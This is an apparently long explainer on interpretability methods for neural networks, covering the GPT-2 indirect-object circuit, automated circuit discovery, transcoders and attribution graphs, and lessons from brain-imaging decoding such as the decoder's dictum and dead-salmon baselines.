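A head attends to a token by giving it a large weight. It computes its weights by comparing a query vector, made at the current position, with a key vector for each token. It then brings over a value vector. Patching can target any of these three vectors.

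Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They altered the sentences by using three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repeated name. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. The three that helped most gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads would copy any name they attended to, the researchers passed the vectors of various names through each head's weights and on to the logits. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

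The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they identified four earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject). When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

Such heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John", or away from the position where it first occurred. To find out which, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Outputs from sentences with unrelated names in the same positions reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Outputs from sentences that kept John as the giver but swapped the two names in the first clause reduced it to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. The heads use both kinds of information, but position has the larger effect.

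The position information comes from the duplicate token heads and the induction heads. Researchers already knew induction heads from repeated text, where these heads predict that whatever followed a word last time will follow it again. In this circuit they mostly help to locate the first "John", so what a head does in one setting may not be what it does in another.

The last group was unexpected. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. This is often called self-repair, and it means that a component can matter a great deal even when removing it has little effect.

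### Testing the list of heads

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by running it alone, with every head outside it set to its average output over the sentences with three unrelated names. Every ordinary task sentence repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would have preserved that information.

The circuit is faithful if its average logit difference is close to the whole model's. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

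A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model uses. If a model contains two independent circuits and needs only one of them, either would pass. Completeness is a stricter criterion. For every subset K of the circuit's heads, the circuit without K should perform like the model without K:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. But when the researchers searched for the worst subsets by adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference, which makes the circuit incomplete by this test.

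A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary heads. For each head, there should be some set of other heads in the circuit such that, once they are removed, removing that head too changes the logit difference. Every head passed this test, although some changed the logit difference by only 1% of its original value.

One score isn't enough to judge a circuit. A simpler circuit with half as many heads as the full circuit, leaving out the negative and backup name movers among others, had a faithfulness gap of just 0.1. It matched the model's performance better than the full circuit did, but it failed the completeness test even on random subsets.

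Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

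The roles of the main groups are better supported than the exact list of heads. Several independent experiments support the account of the name movers and S-inhibition heads, but the eight backup heads were selected using an arbitrary cut-off. The account also omits the MLP blocks. The model can still do the task when any single MLP block except the first is removed, but not when all the later ones are removed together.

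Later work has more often used the circuit as a standard test case than revised it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets only 79.7% of such sentences right. This is probably a stricter measure than the earlier 99.3%, which counted a sentence as right if the model ranked "Mary" above "John", even if another token ranked higher. The circuit is now so well known that language models can describe it from memory, so an AI agent that "rediscovers" it may only be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a description by GPT-5 that gets the main groups right but credits the discovery to Anthropic, where none of Wang's team worked.

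Causal scrubbing, which Barez and colleagues describe, tests a whole explanation. The experimenter replaces an activation with its value from any input that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if the duplicate token heads carry only positions, their outputs from a sentence about Anna and Paul should work just as well. If the explanation is right, the model's behaviour should stay the same when all such swaps are made at once. Barez and colleagues add that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically account for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

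### Automated search

Automated methods can handle the first step, finding the components and connections. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from 2023, starts at the output and works backwards, patching one edge at a time. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, it deletes the edge. Otherwise, it keeps the edge and moves on to those that feed into it. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes that ACDC recovered a known GPT-2 circuit for "greater than" comparisons. ACDC needs a separate run for every edge it tests, and its results depend on the threshold and the order of testing.

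Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of all the edges at once. It multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output metric M changes with that activation h:

effect ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h_clean − h_corrupt)

This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation used to compute gradients during training. But it assumes that the output changes linearly.

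Suppose the metric stays at 0 until an activation passes 1, then rises by 1 for each further unit of activation, and that the activation is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. The true effect is 2. The gradient is 0 at the corrupted value, which gives an estimate of 0, and 1 at the clean value, which gives an estimate of 3. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over points between the two inputs. Here the average is 2/3, which gives the correct estimate, 2/3 × 3 = 2. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that one version of EAP-IG did best on average on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery.

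Other methods use training to learn which edges the network can do without. Barez and colleagues say that these methods usually find sparser circuits, but that the results depend on settings such as the learning rate.

Most of these methods average each edge's score over a set of examples and return a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects that this assumes the network handles every example the same way, which ought to be tested. If the network uses one mechanism for half the true-or-false questions and another for the other half, the average describes a mixture that the network may never use as a whole.

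### From neurons to features

Even a perfect search for a circuit's components would not explain what each component does. A large component such as an MLP block does many unrelated things, and so do many single units. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes one likely reason, called superposition. A network may need to represent more properties than it has units, so it spreads each property over many units. Suppose a layer has two units and must represent three properties. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first property is present, the activations are (1, 0). Reading along the first direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which the next layer can turn into zero. Three properties therefore fit into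 two units, as long as they rarely occur together. When the first and second occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and each of those two properties reads as 0.5 instead of 1.

In this example all three properties change the first unit's activation, so no single label would fit it. But each property still has its own direction, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions without labelled data. It turns a layer's activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

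f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b₁) + b₂), x̂ ≈ W_dec f + b₁

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b₁ and b₂ to bring x̂ close to x while penalizing the number or size of the active features. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

SAEs can show what is present at one point in the network, but they reveal little about how an MLP block turns its input into its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature usually involves very many units, each with its own nonlinear function, so tracing one feature back through the block produces an unmanageably large circuit. They instead used transcoders, which receive the same input as the MLP block and are trained to imitate its output. A transcoder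 is wider than the block, but only a few of its units are active at once. Because these units replace the block's own, a researcher can follow connections from one feature to the next.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) also adds a linear connection around the transcoder. It reports that this version is easier to interpret than an SAE for the same loss in the model's performance.

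### Tracing one answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

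They first built a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features stands in for all the MLP blocks. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The imitation is rough. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original in about half of cases. (They had left out the tokens that were easiest to predict.)

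A transcoder's output differs from the real one, so researchers add error terms that make up the difference on a particular prompt. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The resulting "local" replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. This is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. An edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

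A = a × w

where a is the activation of s, and w is the weight of the connection from s to t. If a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 1. The contributions to a feature add up to its input, because with attention fixed everything between features is linear. The same calculation works for any linear readout at the top of the graph, including a probe.

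Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it. To measure influence on the output, they convert the inputs to each node into shares that add up to 1, multiply the shares along each path to the output, and add up the results. If Texas features supply 40% of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies half the input to the final logit, Texas has an influence of 20% through that path. The researchers then remove the nodes and edges with the least influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Finally, they group similar features by hand, for example all those related to Texas.

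The graph for the Dallas prompt showed both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The other led more directly from Dallas to "Austin".

To check this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model no longer named a capital.

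They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing features can disrupt a model in many ways, but it is hard to see why this swap would produce the capital of California unless the model used the state as an intermediate step.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases come from the successes. Some failures have known causes. The graphs show what information attention moved, but not why the attention weights had the values they did. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the matching of "Aunt" with "Aunt", which simpler methods had already explained. On other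 prompts, the error terms dominate, and the computation can't be traced past them.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but got much worse in later layers.

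Cross-layer transcoders also tend to flatten chains of steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven steps, all through Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but may hide real steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy logical network whose workings were known. The transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers, and the usual sparsity penalty encouraged this. The direct path from Dallas to "Austin" is therefore less certain than the path through Texas, because it could be a longer chain that the transcoder flattened.

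### Circuit research in 2026

Attribution graphs soon spread beyond Anthropic, whose *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing them. Researchers from several laboratories say in a joint report, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, that independent versions of the method have reproduced many of the original findings. They count more than 7,000 graphs made on one public website. They found that the extra linear connection helped transcoders imitate the MLP blocks in GPT-2 but did not help the graphs explain more. They compare an attribution graph to a record of one run of a program. One graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but researchers have to compare many graphs to learn how the model adds in general.

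Other groups have applied the method to models that handle images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws graphs for a version of Google's Gemma 3 that accepts images. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in image generators and finds that influence shifts from the text prompt to the partly generated image as generation proceeds.

Researchers have also returned to single neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons with SAEs were wrong to use the output an MLP block adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the units in the block's wide middle layer. Each of these units passes through its own nonlinear function, so training is more likely to make individual units meaningful. Switching from the block's output to these activations was enough to make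 the circuits about 100 times smaller.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing between singular and plural verbs, and scored each circuit by

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (model − nothing)

where each word stands for the logit difference, and "nothing" for the model with every node ablated. They also scored the rest of the network with the circuit ablated, and called this completeness, although it is a simpler test than the one Wang and colleagues used. An ideal circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. With RelP, a method that replaces a network's nonlinear steps with linear ones before computing gradients, about 200 neurons came close to both.

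This result conflicts with the usual case for transcoders less than it seems to. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features, but they judged them partly on how easy they are to interpret. A few hundred neurons can control an output even if nobody can say what each one represents. However, when Arora and colleagues repeated the test with cities, states and capitals, they found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, and altering these neurons changed the answer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from a much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Neurons need no extra training and leave no error terms, so they now look like a reasonable place to start.

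The tools have improved, but two of the leading teams have given up complete explanation as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term programme of decomposing models into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritises research that could help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months.

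## What has brain imaging taught about interpreting decoders?

Neuroscientists were decoding brain scans long before anyone trained a probe on a language model. Many assumed at first that a successful decoder shows what a brain region represents. They have since found several ways this assumption can fail, most of which also apply to artificial networks.

### Reading categories from visual cortex

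By the late 1990s, researchers had found one area on the underside of the brain that responds most strongly to faces and another that responds most strongly to places. One theory is that the brain handles each of these categories in its own specialised area. *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) tested an alternative, that the whole pattern of strong and weak responses across a wide stretch of cortex distinguishes one kind of object from another.

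Researchers scanned the brains of six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and meaningless images. They split each person's runs into odd and even ones and computed each voxel's response to each category in both halves. They counted a comparison as correct if, for example, the even-run response pattern for chairs correlated better with the odd-run pattern for chairs than with the odd-run pattern for shoes. This simple decoder was right in 96% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

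The specialised areas could not explain this success. When the researchers left out every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories in a comparison, accuracy fell only to 94%. Accuracy was still 83% within the small region that responded most to faces. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that patterns for photographs matched patterns for line drawings of the same category in 96% of comparisons, so the decoder was not relying on details specific to photographs.

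Haxby and colleagues concluded that the brain's representations of faces and objects are spread out and overlapping, and that weak responses are an integral part of them. Their data show that weak responses carry information about the category, but not that the brain uses it. The brain might use only the face area to recognise faces. Haxby and colleagues acknowledged that their results did not explain how brain damage can impair the recognition of faces in particular.

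Cowell and Cottrell later trained an artificial network on six categories of photographs from an earlier fMRI study and applied multivariate pattern analysis to the layer that encoded objects. The results were consistent both with those of Haxby and colleagues and with those of a second fMRI study that had contradicted them. If a single network can produce both sets of results, neither set is enough to choose between the theories.

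According to Hebart and Baker (2017), the use of decoding to study the brain grew out of both decoding for practical prediction and the older method of analyzing one voxel at a time. Some of the confusion about how to interpret decoders comes from this mixed origin. An engineer who wants to move a prosthetic arm can use any signal that predicts the intended movement, but a scientist who wants to understand the brain also has to know which signal the decoder used.

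### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) named the usual inference the decoder's dictum. It holds that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum is false. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they would not count as representations because the tree does not use that information.

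The argument for the dictum starts from the idea that if the brain stores information in a population code, some later part of the brain must be able to decode it. A linear classifier can stand in for the brain's own decoding because it computes a weighted sum, much as a neuron does, so the brain can probably extract whatever the classifier extracts. Ritchie and colleagues reject this last step because linear classifiers are "greedy", meaning that they will use any difference between two conditions that a weighted sum can pick up, even one the brain doesn't use.

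The main example is the primary visual cortex, or V1, one of the best-understood parts of the brain. Many V1 neurons respond to edges of a particular orientation, and neurons with similar preferences sit together in columns. In 2005, two teams showed that a classifier could use fMRI data to identify the orientation of stripes a person was viewing. This was puzzling because a typical voxel is too large to resolve individual columns, so it mixes signals from neurons with different preferences.

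One explanation is that each voxel happens to contain slightly more neurons with some preferences than with others. Suppose a voxel's average responses to vertical and horizontal stripes differ by 0.2 standard deviations of its noise. A classifier that used this voxel alone would be right 54% of the time. With 100 such voxels and independent noise, the separation grows to 0.2 × √100 = 2 standard deviations, and accuracy rises to 84%.

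The small biases could also come from V1's map of the visual field, since voxels may respond slightly more to stripes that point towards the centre of gaze. The classifier would then be using a coarse pattern across the map, not the columns. A third proposal is that the signal comes from the edges of the striped patch. The classifier's arithmetic is the same in all three cases, so high accuracy cannot distinguish between them.

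Researchers already know that V1 encodes orientation, so they can confirm that the conclusion they draw from the decoder is correct. However, the decoder may rely on a signal that has little to do with how V1 encodes orientation. In a less familiar region, researchers would have no independent knowledge to check their conclusion against.

Comparing decoding accuracy between brain regions is also risky. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study in which classifiers reached 86% accuracy in V1 and 65% in V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Yet most neurons in V5/MT+ signal the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. Failure to decode can also mislead. In some areas of the monkey brain, single-neuron recordings show activity that strongly distinguishes individual faces, but an fMRI decoder could not tell the faces apart.

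A probe on an artificial network receives every unit's activation, so it avoids the problem of coarse voxels. But it can still rely on any signal that correlates with the label. For example, if a probe meant to detect whether statements about cities are true has instead learned how famous the cities are, a researcher may remove the probe's direction, see no change in the model's answers, and wrongly conclude that the model does not use information about truth.

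### Does a link to behaviour help?

Ritchie and colleagues cite examples from experiments and reviews to counter the possible objection that no careful researcher believes the dictum. One of these defines decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity". A better objection is that researchers can check whether the decoded information predicts what people do. In one experiment, the category of a shape could be decoded in both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. In the later area only, decoding succeeded on trials that people got right and failed on trials that they got wrong.

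Ritchie and colleagues accept that this is better evidence but consider it insufficient. Information in a region can correlate with behaviour because later regions transform it into a form they can use. The retina is an extreme case. Everything a person recognises by sight depends on its signals, but a neuron could not extract "cat" or "dog" directly from them. Ritchie and colleagues therefore recommend using a psychological model to predict specific features of behaviour from the arrangement of activity patterns.

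Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, used reaction times to test whether behaviour draws on the information a classifier decodes. A linear classifier divides the space of activity patterns with a flat boundary. If the brain makes decisions in a similar way, objects whose patterns lie far from the boundary should be easy to categorise, and people should respond to them faster.

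They used two fMRI datasets, each from 15 people, one with 92 pictures and the other with 118. They trained a classifier on the small cluster of voxels around each voxel, for example to distinguish animate from inanimate objects. They measured how well it classified new data and, separately, whether a picture's distance from the classifier's boundary predicted reaction time. The reaction times came from other people, 50 for each task, who categorised the same pictures online.

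| Distinction | Voxels where it was decodable | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first data set | 11,745 | 6,410 (animate pictures only) |
| Animate or inanimate, second data set | 8,824 | 2,015 (animate pictures only) |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 (faces only) |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 154 (non-food pictures only) |

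Researchers could decode whether objects were animate or inanimate from activity along the whole visual pathway on the underside of the brain and, in the second data set, from prefrontal cortex too. The link with reaction time was strongest near the front of that pathway, and they found no link in prefrontal cortex.

The table probably exaggerates the gap between what is decodable and what the brain can use. The second data set had only 27 animate pictures, so the analysis could easily have missed a real correlation with reaction time. The model may also have been wrong about how the brain turns distance into a decision. Grootswagers and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the other voxels are irrelevant. A correlation also doesn't prove that the brain uses the decoded information, because colourful objects, for instance, might be both easier to decode and quicker to recognise.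 The lack of any correlation for inanimate objects is harder to explain away, since it appeared in both data sets. Unlike a classifier, the brain apparently need not treat the two categories symmetrically.

### A pragmatic definition

One response is to give up the idea that decoding is enough to show representation. On a pragmatic view, a pattern represents something if researchers can decode that thing from it and the pattern causally affects what the system does. Those who hold this view concede the main point to Ritchie and colleagues, whose definition of a representation already requires it to play a role in the system.

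Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish between whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later stages can use, and whether those stages actually use it. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls is usually useless, even if the rat's brain encodes it in an easily decodable form. The texture becomes useful if the rat wants to climb out. The retina's information about objects is useful but in the wrong format. Information can also be useful and in the right format without affecting behaviour.

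Baker and colleagues accept more than one definition of representation because researchers have different goals. An engineer comparing the layers of a network may care only about how much information each one carries. But someone who says that a model "represents" truth usually wants to explain its answers, and that requires evidence that the model uses its information about truth.

The pragmatic view also requires a connection between the decoded information and the causal effect. Damage to V1 disrupts almost everything a person does by sight, and a decoder can extract many properties from V1, but these facts do not show that any one of those properties guides behaviour. To show that, researchers would have to change the decoded property alone and check whether behaviour changes accordingly. They can attempt this directly in artificial networks, where they have found decodable information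 that the network does not use.

### Which causal claims do the data support?

Neuroscientists often have only recordings of brain activity, and *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) shows which causal claims those recordings can support. The answer depends partly on whether the model is an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, or a decoding model, which predicts the condition from the activity. It also depends on whether the condition is a stimulus that the experimenter sets or a response that she measures.

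A measurement is relevant in an encoding model if it varies with the condition, and in a decoding model if it still helps to predict the condition when all the other measurements are known. In the rules below, a dash means that the researcher has fitted only the other kind of model.

| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | Stimulus set by the experimenter | Response measured |
|---|---|---|---|
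| Yes | – | Effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| No | – | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| – | Yes | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| – | No | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect only | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Gives context for other measurements | Gives context for other measurements |
| No | No | Neither effect nor context | Neither cause nor context |

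The first row is the most useful. If the experimenter chooses stimuli at random, brain activity cannot have influenced the choice, and nothing else can have influenced both. Brain activity that varies with the stimulus must therefore be an effect of it.

A decoder alone cannot show which measurements the stimulus affects, because relevance to decoding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a measurement to be an effect of the stimulus. Suppose the stimulus S affects measurement X₁, which also picks up background activity X₂, so that S → X₁ ← X₂. The decoder can use X₂ to subtract the background from X₁, so X₂ is relevant although the stimulus does not affect it. (This is the shared-noise example of Haufe and colleagues in causal form.) In the chain S → X₁ → X₂, the stimulus does affect X₂, but X₂ is irrelevant to a decoder that has X₁, because it adds no information about S.

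Responses are harder to interpret because the experimenter does not control them. Weichwald and colleagues discuss the claim that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, improves memory by influencing the hippocampus. If so, amygdala activity should correlate with memory, and the correlation should disappear once hippocampal activity is controlled for. Both predictions would also hold if the hippocampus influenced the amygdala and memory separately. If the data confirm them, researchers can conclude only that the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory.

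Using encoding and decoding models on the same data can reveal more than using either alone. Weichwald and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 people, who saw a cue either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Rhythms in several brain areas differed between the two conditions. Rhythms in the higher areas did not help the decoder once it had the others, which suggests that the cue affected them only through other brain activity.

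For a language model, the statement is the stimulus and the model's answer is the response. If a unit's average activation differs between true and false statements, and the researcher has balanced the names and wording, then something about the statements' truth affects the unit. If it differs between runs in which the model answers "True" and "False", the unit may help produce the answer, or it may reflect something else that influences the answer, such as how familiar the city is. The probe's weights don't show whether truth affects a unit or whether the unit helps produce the answer. Haufe and colleagues' conversion of weights into an activation pattern helps because it turns a linear decoder into an encoding model.

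The rules for combining models do not transfer as easily to artificial networks. They assume that variables are independent only where the causal structure makes them so, and exact copies violate this assumption. Suppose a statement affects one unit and a second unit copies it exactly. Neither unit improves a decoder that already has the other, so the rules would classify both as indirect effects, even though the statement affects the first directly. Noise makes exact copies rare in brain measurements, but artificial networks have no such noise.

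Researchers who study artificial networks can set an activation themselves, as experimenters in brain imaging set a stimulus. Any later activation or output that varies with that activation is then an effect of it.

### Decision signals across the mouse brain

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, has used decoding on a much larger scale. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings that 12 laboratories made from 139 mice. They inserted fine probes 699 times and covered 279 brain areas. The recordings contain 621,733 units, some of which are mixtures of several neurons, and 75,708 units passed strict tests for being single neurons.

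All the mice did the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned water, while a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a short wait. The patch varied in contrast and was sometimes invisible. For a stretch of trials it appeared on one side 80% of the time, then the more likely side switched without warning. The mice learned to use this bias, and chose correctly on 58.7% of trials with no visible patch. They were correct on 81.4% of trials overall.

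In the tenth of a second before the wheel first moved, the researchers could decode the mouse's choice from many regions, including the hindbrain, midbrain, thalamus, cerebellum, motor cortex and even visual cortex. They could decode the side of the stimulus from fewer regions. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain.

Meshulam and colleagues warn that their decoders do not separate correlated variables. The mice were right on about 81% of trials, so a decoder could predict the side of the stimulus about 81% of the time from a region that encoded only the choice. The team therefore also compared trials that differed in one variable and matched on the others. Only 0.5% of neurons responded to the side of the stimulus in this analysis, and even in visual cortex the share was no more than about 10%. The share there may be low because many visual neurons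 respond to a part of the screen where no patch appeared. This analysis can also miss weak signals spread over many neurons, which decoding would detect, so it found fewer regions partly because it is less sensitive.

The experimenters controlled the side of the stimulus, so they can treat the remaining differences as its effects. But the choice was a response, so a region that predicts it may contribute to the decision, receive a copy of it, or reflect an expectation that also influenced it. Meshulam and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which silencing regions thought to be involved in decisions sometimes had little effect on behaviour. Their map of choice signals is a good starting point for finding where the brain makes the choice, but it does not establish the location.

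The mice's mistakes made it possible to separate stimulus from choice. A very accurate language model makes few mistakes. If it judges 99% of 600 statements correctly, only the six it gets wrong can distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for the model's answer.

### Testing the methods on a chip and a dead fish

Nobody knows the right answer for a brain, so an analysis of one can't be checked against it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor found in early home computers and games consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor without noise.

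Some of the processor's transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, as a visual neuron might be. When Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time, they found some that only one game needed. These transistors carry out basic operations, such as parts of addition, that the game happens to depend on, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". The methods found real structure in the data but did not show how the processor is organised into parts such as registers and an arithmetic unit.

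A designed chip differs from a brain or a trained network, so methods that fail on the chip may work on the others. The games were also very coarse behaviours, and a finer comparison might have revealed more. Still, the experiment shows that complete, noiseless data are not enough to make these analyses informative. This matters for artificial networks because their data are just as complete.

Researchers can also test a method on data where there is nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that appeared to respond, because it ran so many tests. If none of the 150,000 voxels in a human brain respond to a stimulus, a test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand will pick out about 150 of them. Standard corrections for multiple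 comparisons remove these false positives.

Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that research on artificial networks has the same weakness. They replaced all the weights in BERT, an early transformer language model, with random numbers. A probe on this untrained network could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many random networks with the same architecture and ask how often these do as well as the trained one. With B random networks, the p-value is

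p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160M. Here they randomised only the layers and kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this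 to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference between the two was clear by the last layers.

The dead salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so its apparent responses were false. A random network differs because it still carries information about its input. A probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with negative reviews even if that vector is random. The probe does decode sentiment, but it would be a mistake to credit the network's training for this. Méloux and colleagues make a similar point about parts of speech, where the layers that failed the test still contained the information. The sentiment result also doesn't show that training adds nothing, since the trained BERT's advantage grew towards its later layers.

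The right comparison therefore depends on the claim. Shuffling the labels shows what a probe can score when there is nothing to learn. Randomising every weight shows how much is decodable without any training, and randomising the layers while keeping the trained embeddings shows how much was already in the embeddings. Researchers can also rotate the activation space at random, which mixes the units together but preserves all distances. This can test whether individual units have a special role, because the rotation removes whatever was special about them. An ordinary linear probe does equally well after a rotation, so this comparison cannot test whether a property is linearly decodable.

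## If information can be decoded, does the network use it?

Even when a probe decodes information perfectly, the network might not use it. The network may also depend on information that the probe misses. Both can happen in networks small enough to check by hand.

### Two toy networks

The first network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. Two hidden units copy them, so h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. The output is

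y = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

A probe on the hidden units can decode x₂ with 100% accuracy, because h₂ is a copy of it. But the weight from h₂ to the output is zero, so changing h₂ has no effect on y. Real networks can also end up with unused signals like this, because training rewards correct outputs and often does little to discourage signals that don't affect them.

The second network has the same hidden units, but its output is 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. This function is called exclusive-or, or XOR. Two more units with the ReLU function are enough to compute it:

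y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − 2 × ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

If both hidden units are 0, the output is 0. If one is 1, the output is 1 − 0 = 1, and if both are 1, it is 2 − 2 = 0.

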